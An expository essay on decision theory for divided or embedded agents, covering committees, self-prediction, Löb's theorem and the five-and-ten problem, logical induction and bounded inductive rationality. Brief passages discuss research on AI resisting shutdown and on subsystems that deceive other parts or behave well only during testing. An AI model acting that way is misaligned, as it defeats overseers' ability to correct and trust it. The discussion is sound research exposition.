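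Wentworth represents a person choosing a pizza as a committee in which every member has a veto. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both will agree to trade plain cheese for either topping, but one of them will veto any later swap between pepperoni and mushrooms. She therefore ends up with whichever topping she is offered first. Nobody can take money from her through a cycle of trades, because she never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. He suggests that a committee may describe human behaviour better than a single utility function does.

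Such a representation is weak evidence that she contains committee members. Her preferences might be incomplete because she lacks information or hasn't worked out how to compare the toppings. Wentworth also left out uncertainty, so his committee members have no credences that could differ.

He later changed his mind about where such committees end up, and credits Nate Soares, whose *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* recounts some of their discussions. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the new argument with another pizza. John and David order together and each can veto a change. Their utilities include:

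| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could each give up a veto and in effect exchange some mushroom pizzas for pepperoni.

Suppose that over 100 evenings they can expect 20 chances to change mushroom for anchovy and 40 chances to change anchovy for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John gains 60, but David gains 40 from the first kind of change and loses 40 from the second, so he has no reason to sign. They agree instead that John will give up his veto for certain, and that a coin toss will decide whether David gives up his. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with 20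 pepperoni pizzas, and each man expects to gain 20.

Without the two vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as one person with a utility function might. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can always find a contract like this when one option is better than another and a third is comparable with neither. Only a committee with no such set of three options has nothing more to gain, and they show that a single utility function can describe its choices. They conclude that the members have an incentive to become a single maximiser.

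Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), suggests training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that they stay useful but don't resist being switched off. If such agents tend to complete their preferences, that safeguard may not last. Wentworth and Lorell say that anyone who wants to rely on incomplete preferences has to find a way around their argument.

Critics of the argument, in a discussion that continued into 2026, question whether what holds for a committee also holds for a single agent. The contract makes John and David better off, but an agent with the same incomplete preferences and no internal members may not need one. Suppose she has a mushroom pizza and knows she will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. If she judges each offer separately, she refuses the anchovy and may never get the pepperoni. If she compares whole plans, she sees that accepting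 both offers gets her pepperoni, which she prefers to mushroom, so she won't choose a plan that leaves her with mushroom. After planning this way, she still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

This reply seems right about an agent who can make a plan and keep to it. It applies less well to a committee whose members veto one change at a time, and those members can gain from a contract. So whether a divided person tends to become a single maximiser depends on whether her parts can already plan together.

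Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the members have the same beliefs about which trades will come up. If David expected 80 chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni and John expected only 20, they might find no probability that suited them both. They could bet on the difference instead, as Alice and Bob do with their cake. But then, as in Critch's theorem, the aims of whoever turns out to be right will count for more, and no fixed utility function over pizzas will describe what they order.

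Even shared beliefs may not be enough if the pizzeria offers only the trades it expects the pair to accept, because it will change its offers once they sign. The pair based their contract on how often each trade came up before, so they would need a forecast that stays correct after the pizzeria reacts to the contract.

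## Self-reference when the predictor is inside the agent (from 1999)

The pizzeria is hard to forecast because it changes its offers in response to the contract. A person who reacts to forecasts about her own choices can be even harder to forecast, because her reaction may make every forecast wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, by the philosopher Amanda Askell, describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, and a rebellious test subject called Bob. The machine is just as accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its predictions. But if he learns that it gives an act a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if he learns that the probability is lower, he does. The researchers then have the machine predict what Bob will do if they show him the prediction.

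No forecast the machine gives can be right. If it gives a 90% chance that Bob will raise his hand, he keeps it down, and if it gives 10%, he raises it. At exactly 50%, he is certain to keep it down. In Skyrms's process, the contrary diner could settle at 50% because her inclination changed gradually with the forecast. Bob's behaviour switches all at once, so there is no fixed point.

Askell traces the contradiction to three assumptions: that some process always predicts accurately, that some process always does something other than what is predicted of it, and that the first process's prediction can be given to the second. For the halting problem, mathematicians reject the first assumption, since no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. For a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather, people usually reject the second. Rejecting the third is less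 attractive, because the machine would have to break down whenever someone tried to show Bob its output. Askell suggests that we may have to accept some unpredictability, which is not very surprising when a prediction affects the predicted event.

Bob could also be both the machine and the rebel, very good at predicting himself and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts. As with the contrary diner, his predicting part could stay accurate only if its forecasts didn't reach his choosing part, which then couldn't use them. Dividing Bob therefore only moves the self-reference to the channel between the parts, where a designer can at least control what gets through.

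Joyce thought it a fallacy to treat the likelihood of an act as a reason for or against it. But Askell argues that if someone enjoys defying predictions, their beliefs about those predictions give that person a good reason to act one way or the other. A general ban on such reasons therefore needs a defence other than the charge of fallacy.

### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares self-referential choices with the liar paradox, the puzzle of a sentence that calls itself false. In one of his examples, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. A completely trustworthy Mr Z promises him a further $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus, but then it is the rational choice and earns nothing extra. The same problem arises if Adam switches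 to two boxes because he hopes that choice is now irrational. Someone who took one box on a whim would get the bonus, and would probably be surprised by it. But Adam can't use the promise as a reason for his choice, so he should ignore it and take the $20.

Another example includes a predictor. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, a good judge of people, warns Eve that Clive probably won't keep his promise, and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve averages her own credences with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra a weight that depends on her record:

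| | Utility | Eve's credence | Cassandra's credence | Average, Cassandra weighted 0.8 | Average, Cassandra weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Eve loses the money | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Value of lending | | 8.90 | −3.30 | −0.86 | 0.36 |

Refusing is worth 0, and lending is worth less than that at Cassandra's starting weight of 0.8, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's forecast that Eve will lend and lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7, where lending is worth more than 0. If Eve lends instead, she confirms the forecast and raises the weight above 0.8, so she should have refused.

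Gaifman replies that a person can't use an expert's advice to guide a choice and also count that choice as evidence of the expert's reliability. Eve should keep the warning about Clive, drop the forecast about herself, and refuse. His general rule, the acyclicity principle, is that a person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options but not to her choosing among them. He makes an exception for choices meant as signals to other people, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that she knows you came. A person's probability for her own act refers to the choosing, so both Levi's and Spohn's theses follow from the principle.

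The rule works like Rabinowicz's screen, since it lets the forecast about Clive reach Eve's choosing part but blocks the forecast about Eve. A deliberator of Skyrms's kind could get out of the loop another way. If lending would leave Cassandra's weight at about 0.8, the deliberator could stop with a credence of about 0.3 that she will lend, where both options are worth 0. But she would still have to break the tie, whereas Gaifman's Eve has an answer.

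Gaifman also divides the agent explicitly. On his account, someone who estimates the probability that she will accept a job offer has delegated the decision to a partner who acts by feel and whom she has observed long enough to assess. The estimate is no longer circular, because the partner makes the decision. He describes a person who acts to convince herself of something as two people with a single payoff. His example is the heroine of Godard's film *Breathless*, who turns her lover in to the police to prove to herself that she doesn't love him. Bodner and Prelec's actor and interpreter are related in much the same way.

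His ban is harder to accept for the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where it rules out the argument that the twins reason alike, so if one cooperates, the other will too. Gaifman objects that similarity doesn't make two choices depend on each other, just as two identical coins land independently. That seems right about coins, and perhaps about human twins, but two copies of a deterministic program must give the same output for the same input. An agent that ignored this would be ignoring something that determines its payoff.

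### Agents inside their environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and is made of the same kind of parts, and it may contain copies of her. Alexei can compare how the game would respond to each button, but Emmy will take only one action, which is itself a fact about her world, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose a better action than the rest.

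Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. To evaluate the other option, she needs the probability of an outcome given that she takes the $5:

P(outcome, given $5) = P(outcome and $5) / P($5) = 0/0

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, note that an agent can't deliberate about an act if its model of the world gives that act zero probability, because it can't condition on the act. They avoid the problem by requiring the model to give every available act a positive probability. This requirement is close to Levi's weak thesis, but it conflicts with the strong one, since the model needs a probability for every option. It also builds a known inaccuracy into the model, because the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

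Rabinowicz's proposal that a person can have conditional credences without act credences would also avoid the 0/0. But neither solution ensures that the conditional credences are sensible. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that will take its best option only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. Suppose the right-hand path is worth 10, the left-hand path is worth 5, and damage subtracts 20 from the outcome. Since the agent goes right only when damaged, going right seems to be worth −10. It therefore goes left, and an undamaged agent never finds out that the right-hand path is better.

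### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can make a similar mistake with no uncertainty at all. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, credits Vladimir Slepnev with constructing a concrete agent that does so. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the universe is a program that outputs whatever the agent outputs, so taking $10 yields 10 and taking $5 yields 5. The agent is a program with access to both source codes, including its own. It has three lines:

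1. Spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

The program looks safe, since taking $5 is never really better. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □X standing for "X is provable", it can be written

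□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Let P be a sentence that joins two claims: if the agent outputs 5, so does the universe, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 0. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search finds a proof with x greater than y, so the agent outputs 5.
2. The universe then outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
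3. The agent doesn't output 10. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from the two source codes.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The search finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no false step, and P is true because the agent takes the $5. The mistake is to treat "if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 0" as information about what would happen if the agent took the $10. More thinking time doesn't correct this, because the agent fails precisely when it has enough time to find the proof.

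Demski and Garrabrant admit that the program is slightly rigged, because finding a proof can only lead it to output 5. A fairer agent could consider the shortest proofs first, whichever act they favour, and it would then take the $10 because the genuine proofs are very short. But in a universe that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the spurious proof may be shorter. Uncertainty doesn't help much either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when reasoning about that 95% case.

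The problem arises when the agent evaluates an act it doesn't take. Fallenstein points out that an agent looking only for an act that provably yields at least 7 would be safe, because it only needs a true statement about the act it goes on to perform. An agent that looks for something provably better than a fallback option can still undervalue the fallback in the same way.

We can regard the proof search as the program's predicting part and the last two lines as its choosing part, though nobody describes the program as divided. The circle remains, because the predicting part has the choosing part's code and the choosing part acts on the predicting part's proofs. We could break the circle by giving the predicting part only the universe's code, with a blank where the agent's output goes. It would then prove that outputting 5 yields 5 and outputting 10 yields 10, but nothing about which one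 the agent outputs. This puts it in Alexei's position. The solution works unless the universe contains a twin or a predictor whose behaviour depends on the agent's code. In that case, the blank hides information the agent needs.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

One repair keeps the agent's code available but makes the agent as contrary as Bob. Before it compares its options, the agent looks for proofs that it won't take one of them. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option at once. Fallenstein lists this rule among Slepnev's solutions under the name "playing chicken". If the agent's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof. A proof that it won't take the $10 would cause it to take the $10, and so would prove something false.

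*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir Nesov, 2012) explains how this blocks spurious proofs. Suppose there is a genuine proof that taking the $10 yields 10. If there were also a spurious proof that taking it yields 0, the two could be combined into a slightly longer proof that the agent doesn't take the $10. An agent that first checks all proofs up to that combined length would find this proof, and the rule would then make it take the $10. A sound system would have proved something false, which is impossible. The agent therefore can't find the spurious proof in time, and it takes the $10. A reader objected that checking more proofs might also lengthen the genuine ones, since the number of steps is part of the agent's code. Nesov agreed that this was possible in general, but not in his example.

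The rule resembles the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, especially its weak version. While the agent deliberates, it can't prove that it will reject any of its options, but it can still prove what would follow from each, just as Levi allowed conditional credences about acts. Nesov values this difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where "I cooperate" must remain unprovable but "if I cooperate, the other agent cooperates" can be provable and useful. Gaifman's principle would exclude that conditional if it depended on the agents reasoning alike.

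Levi and Nesov have different reasons, though. Levi wanted to keep every option open, whereas Nesov thought a proof that an act won't happen is dangerous because anything then follows from the assumption that it does. Nesov's rule is also a feature that a designer adds, and the five-and-ten program still compares its options and acts without it. And the rule doesn't support the strong thesis, because it concerns proofs and doesn't rule out a credence of 0.7.

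Some agents are protected from self-fulfilling proofs about their own actions without an explicit rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first option it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it won't take some option, it could also prove that this option leads to the best outcome, so it would take the option and make the first proof wrong. No such proof exists, then, if its axioms are consistent. In the five-and-ten program, by contrast, the rejected act looks worst, so the program avoids it and the proof is correct.

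The protection depends on the choosing part following the advice. Suppose High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and the algorithm instead evaluates the options of a program that always picks Low. It can prove that the program never picks Medium, and may therefore recommend Medium as the best option. A predicting part could make the same mistake when advising a choosing part that always picks the same option.

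### Random acts and random answers

A less drastic repair is to make the agent occasionally try each option at random (epsilon-exploration). An agent that sometimes takes the $10 will see that it gets $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this as the chicken rule's counterpart for agents that learn. The paper finds the five-and-ten mistake in a system where traders bet on what will happen. A trader can repeatedly make an act look bad without losing money, because the agent then avoids the act.

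The random acts have to surprise the agent itself, or it could treat them as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that if the agent is too sure of its act, it should take a different one. The predicting part can then assign an act a probability of 0.99 but not 1.

Their example of a security guard shows a problem with this repair. An applicant for the job must convince an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft may go well, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or doesn't think a single lapse is worth punishing. An applicant who learned from this that stealing works, and made it a policy, would not get the job. The agent learns from random acts what happens when it acts unpredictably, but it needs to know how others will respond to its predictable behaviour.

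Another approach randomises the forecast. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who can predict each other and want to win would keep switching moves, but if both choose each move with probability one third, neither can do better by changing strategy. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano extended this idea in 2015 to a device called a reflective oracle. An ordinary oracle answers questions that no program can, such as whether any given program will stop. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself, which an ordinary one can't do, and it avoids contradiction by answering at random where a definite answer would be wrong.

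Suppose the contrary diner asks such an oracle whether her chance of ordering red is above one half. She orders white if it answers yes and red if it answers no. If it always answered yes, it would be wrong because she would never order red, and if it always answered no, it would be wrong because she would always order red. If it answers yes half the time, her chance of ordering red is exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may give either answer.

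This solves the problem of the channel, because the predicting part's output reaches the choosing part and remains consistent with what the choosing part does. But the oracle can only send Bob a yes or no that he can't foresee. If it reported the number 0.5, he would certainly refuse and the number would be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited computing power, so they already know every consequence of their beliefs, unlike Emmy, who is smaller than her world.

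### Parts with aims of their own

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent with an epistemic subsystem that aims for accurate beliefs and an instrumental subsystem that uses those beliefs to measure how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable, deceiving the epistemic one may become easier than improving the world. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's actor tries something similar when it seeks a good grade from the interpreter. Demski and Garrabrant don't consider their two-part design very realistic, but they think a system should not depend on its parts staying equally powerful.

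The predicting part can also exploit the channel, perhaps without lying. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if someone would fulfil more than one possible prediction, a predictor can control her by choosing which one to tell her. Suppose a suggestible diner orders whatever she expects to order. "Red" and "white" are then both self-fulfilling predictions, so a predicting part that prefers white wine can get it by predicting white. She can defend herself by deciding in advance how she will respond to each forecast. The contrary diner has done this, but in a way that makes accurate forecasts impossible.

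A designer may not know that such parts exist. An agent can solve a hard problem by searching through many possible procedures, and the best one it finds may pursue a goal of its own. For example, a search for something that makes good pizza might produce a procedure whose goal is to knead dough. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced organisms that want many other things. Such a part might even behave well only during testing. These parts could also influence the agent's choice through channels nobody has identified, whereas a deliberately designed division has at least a known channel to control.

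### When an agent can trust its later self

If the parts are successive selves, the earlier one may be able to change the later one. Strotz's planner did this by restricting her later options, but an embedded agent might rewrite its own code. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an earlier self trusts a later one if, given the chance, the earlier self would not prefer to modify the later one. They ask when an agent's way of making decisions leads its earlier selves to trust its later ones.

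Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too. An agent that acts on proofs would like to know that whatever its later self proves is true. But if its system could prove "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every sentence, including false ones. Agents that trust their later selves without this knowledge often risk putting a task off forever, because they can always do it later. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on this.

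Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money, so you would refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so your earlier self would want to change a later self who would refuse. An updateless agent pays, so its earlier self has no reason to change it.

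In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. If it can get a result by rewriting itself to do something, it can get the same result by just doing it. They don't find this proof very satisfying, because it doesn't require one self to trust another. They want a result for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do.

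The other version chooses one response at a time and has to predict the rest. Suppose such an agent twice chooses between a red and a green button, and doesn't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its credence that the other press is green is q, its expected payoff is $10q for green and $5(1 − q) for red, so it presses red whenever q is below one third. A pessimistic agent can therefore end up with only $5, just as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver could settle on a bad plan, and it would have a reason to modify itself. A second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption that Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable".

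Their third theorem gives conditions under which an earlier self, reasoning about its later self's choice, has nothing to gain by forcing a particular act on it. The earlier self knows that its later self will take whichever act the decision rule ranks highest, but not which act that is. It can modify only one other choice at a time, it gains nothing from the modification itself, and the two choices don't interfere with each other. It also values "whatever my later self judges best" at least as highly as the best particular act it could force. If forcing A is worth 8 and forcing B is worth 6, for example, it has to value leaving the choice open at 8 or more.

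Most of the difficulty is now in that last assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent could satisfy the assumption by overestimating its later self, so trust in this sense doesn't imply that the later self deserves it. The proof also needs a predicting part that can assign expectations to its own expectations, which raises problems of self-reference again. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches, and think better results will need a theory of agents that haven't yet worked out the consequences of their own beliefs. They propose to start from logical induction, a 2016 theory that requires beliefs to be hard for betting strategies with limited computing power to exploit.

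## Parts that bid for control of the choice (from 2016)

A predicting part often has to estimate something it could work out but hasn't yet, such as the result of a long calculation or its own agent's next act. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore be certain of every digit of π.

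To deal with this, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, put a market inside the reasoner. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are computer programs that buy or sell shares based on each day's prices.

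The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books, which a reasoner can violate just by not knowing a theorem that the bookmaker knows. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the weaker requirement. They derive other good properties by describing a trader who would make unlimited profits if the property failed. For example, if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. They compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

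Some sentences are about the market's own prices. Askell's rebellious Bob, who raises his hand only if the forecast probability that he will is below 50%, behaves like the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". The price approaches 50 cents, because if it stayed well below, the sentence would be true every day and traders would buy it, and if it stayed well above, they would sell. On any given day a tiny difference in the price still decides whether the sentence is true, but traders can't exploit this, because their orders must change continuously with the price. A trader can't order 100 shares at 49.99 cents and none at 50 without reducing the order gradually in between. The same restriction guarantees that a stable set of prices exists.

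*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that "you will assign probability less than 80% to this claim at 10am tomorrow". Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below. The predicting part can thus show Bob its forecast without contradiction, if it gives a number near 50% and doesn't try to be right about each day.

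The idea was still in use in 2026, when *Math for AI safety* presented logical induction as one way for a program to estimate, before finding a proof either way, whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate.

### Why the prices can't make the choice

A logical inductor supplies credences but doesn't choose anything. The obvious next step is to add a part that reads the prices and chooses the act with the highest forecast payoff. This part needs contracts on what each act would bring. For example, a contract on the $10 bill could pay whatever the agent receives if it takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5 instead, the market cancels the contract and refunds the price.

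Now suppose that contracts on the $5 trade at their true value of $5, but a rich, pessimistic trader will sell any number of contracts on the $10 for $1 each. A better-informed trader buys 50 of them. If the agent took the $10, the pessimist would lose 50 × $9 = $450. But the choosing part compares $5 with $1 and takes the $5, so both traders get their money back. The pessimist can block the better act forever without losing money, and the better-informed trader never earns the money it would need to move the price. The market settles only the contracts on the $5, which are priced accurately, so these prices can still satisfy the criterion. The agent makes the same mistake as the program that proved it would get nothing by taking the $10.

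Markets among people have this weakness too. In a decision market, traders forecast the results of each possible decision, and a decision-maker, such as a company's board, acts on the forecasts. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that manipulating the forecasts for rejected decisions costs nothing, because trades on those decisions are void.

A single forecaster can distort the choice even if she cares only about her accuracy. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success, plan B has a 10% chance, and her penalty is the square of her forecast's error. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if the decision-maker picks A, but only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if he picks B, because B's outcome is easier to predict. She therefore does better to give A a 5% chance, so that he picks B. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas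 Sandholm that no scoring rule of this symmetric kind lets a decision-maker reliably find and take the act he most prefers. The paper proposes competition between predictors as a remedy. A predicting part that aims only at accuracy could distort its agent's choices in the same way.

If the agent took the $10 at random on 1% of days, the pessimist would lose an average of $4.50 a day and eventually run out of money. Chen, Kash and Ruberry find that a decision-maker who wants strictly honest forecasts has to give every act some chance of being taken, even one that looks bad. They also show that asking an expert to recommend an act, instead of forecasting the results of all of them, can reveal the best act without random choices. For example, an expert who receives a tenth of whatever the recommended act earns has no reason to recommend a worse one.

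### Promises and tests

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer base a theory of choice on recommendations. They consider using a logical inductor's prices to maximise expected utility, but reject this because of the problem with untaken acts, which they credit to Garrabrant. Random exploration would help, but they don't think rationality should require it.

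The agent faces an endless series of choices. At each choice t it takes an option, states an estimate eₜ of the reward, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent doesn't take. A hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option at each choice and promises a reward hₜ for taking it. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those it can compute within some time limit. It has to meet two conditions.

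The agent must not overestimate. Its average overestimate over the first T choices,

(1/T) × Σ (eₜ − rₜ),

must not stay above zero by any fixed amount as T grows.

The agent must also cover every hypothesis in the set. It rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more (hₜ) than the agent expects to get (eₜ). It tests a hypothesis by taking the option the hypothesis recommends, and the hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over its tests. To cover a hypothesis, the agent must either reject it only finitely many times or test it enough that its record falls without limit over the choices where the agent rejects it. So the agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects, but it can ignore one that promises less.

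An agent that meets both conditions is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Either condition would be easy to meet alone, since an agent that always estimated 0 would never overestimate, and one that always estimated 1 would never reject anything. Meeting both is harder, because an agent with high estimates must earn high rewards, and one with low estimates must test the hypotheses that promise more.

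We can apply the theory to the $5 and the $10 by treating them as rewards of 0.25 and 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises 0.5. Every test yields that reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is always at least 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate on average in the long run, it must also earn an average of at least 0.5, and only the $10 pays that much. The share of choices in which it takes the $5 therefore tends to zero.

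The spurious counterfactual "If the agent took the $10, it would get nothing" gives a value to an act that the agent didn't take. A BRIA gives such acts no value, so the counterfactual plays no part in this argument. A pessimistic hypothesis can recommend the $5 and correctly promise 0.25, but the agent can still test the hypothesis that recommends the $10.

The same feature deals with an offer that contradicts whatever the agent predicts. Option A gives a certain reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. No agent can always know the value of both options and take the better one, because choosing A makes B better and choosing B makes A better. A BRIA learns to take A. Whenever it does, B would have given more, but no hypothesis can earn that reward, because B gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

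Oesterheld and colleagues also explain why hypotheses need to make promises. A simpler agent would try various policies and repeat those with the highest average reward. Suppose its options are numbers between 0 and 1, and its reward is the number it picks. One policy picks the highest number, and another picks the lowest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the highest. If the agent tests the first policy only when every number is below 0.5, and the second only when some are higher, the worse policy will have the better average. If policies make promises, the first can promise exactly the number it will pick and deliver it, whichever choices the agent tests it on.

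### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such an agent can exist by building one that holds an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

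Suppose one hypothesis honestly recommends the $10, and another tries to block it by recommending the $5 and promising 0.6. The blocker starts with a wealth of 1.1 and the honest hypothesis with 0.6.

| Choice | Blocker's bid | Honest bid | The agent takes | Blocker's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | $5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | $5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | $10 | 0.40 |

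The blocker loses 0.35 each time, because it pays 0.6 and gets back 0.25. The pessimist in the market could block the $10 at no cost, but to do the same the blocker must pay more for control of the choice than the $5 is worth.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance at each choice, so that an early run of bad luck can't exclude it permanently. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) at choice n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the combined allowance per choice shrinks towards zero. Over the first million choices, the first hypothesis on the list receives about 14.4. If it spent everything on blocking, it could outbid a fully funded honest hypothesis only about 60 times.

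The allowances also show why the agent meets both conditions. The agent's estimates are the winning bids, so whenever it overestimates, a hypothesis loses the amount of the overestimate. Hypotheses can't lose more than they have received, and with this schedule they receive less than 24 in total over a million choices. The agent's average overestimate is therefore below 0.000024. A hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have too little money to back its promise. If this keeps happening even though its allowances grow without limit in total, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

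### What the theorems guarantee

A BRIA needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, by a factor that can grow as slowly as its designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is necessary. If the agent had only as much time as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject that hypothesis every time without ever testing it. This contrary hypothesis resembles Bob. An agent can cover its whole set of hypotheses only if none of them can compute all the agent's choices and estimates.

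Another theorem states that if at each choice the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever taken, then in the long run it earns at least the average of Lₜ. So nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could always walk away with what it has. The theorem also implies that a BRIA learns to take only box A in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable, because a hypothesis that recommends one box can then promise the million and be right. Causal decision theorists would object that the two boxes together always contain $1,000 more than box A alone, though testing never shows this.

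A similar result covers rewards that the agent can't predict. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other gives a known reward x. If the agent can't guess such digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known reward when x is above 0.5. A hypothesis can recommend the digit and promise 0.49, and its record will rise by an average of 0.01 per test. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should simply compute the digit, which may be impossible in practice.

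These results differ from those in most work on learning from repeated choices, where the goal is to minimise regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what another option would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimising regret lowers the agent's earnings. If p is the probability that the agent chooses option 1, option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always chooses option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25.

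The guarantees have two serious limits. They hold only in the long run, so they don't ensure that any particular choice is good, including one that the agent faces only once. And an agent that must keep testing tempting hypotheses will sometimes take bad options. This lowers the average reward only slightly if each reward is between 0 and 1 and the agent always gets another choice, but a single test could destroy the agent if one of the options is fatal.

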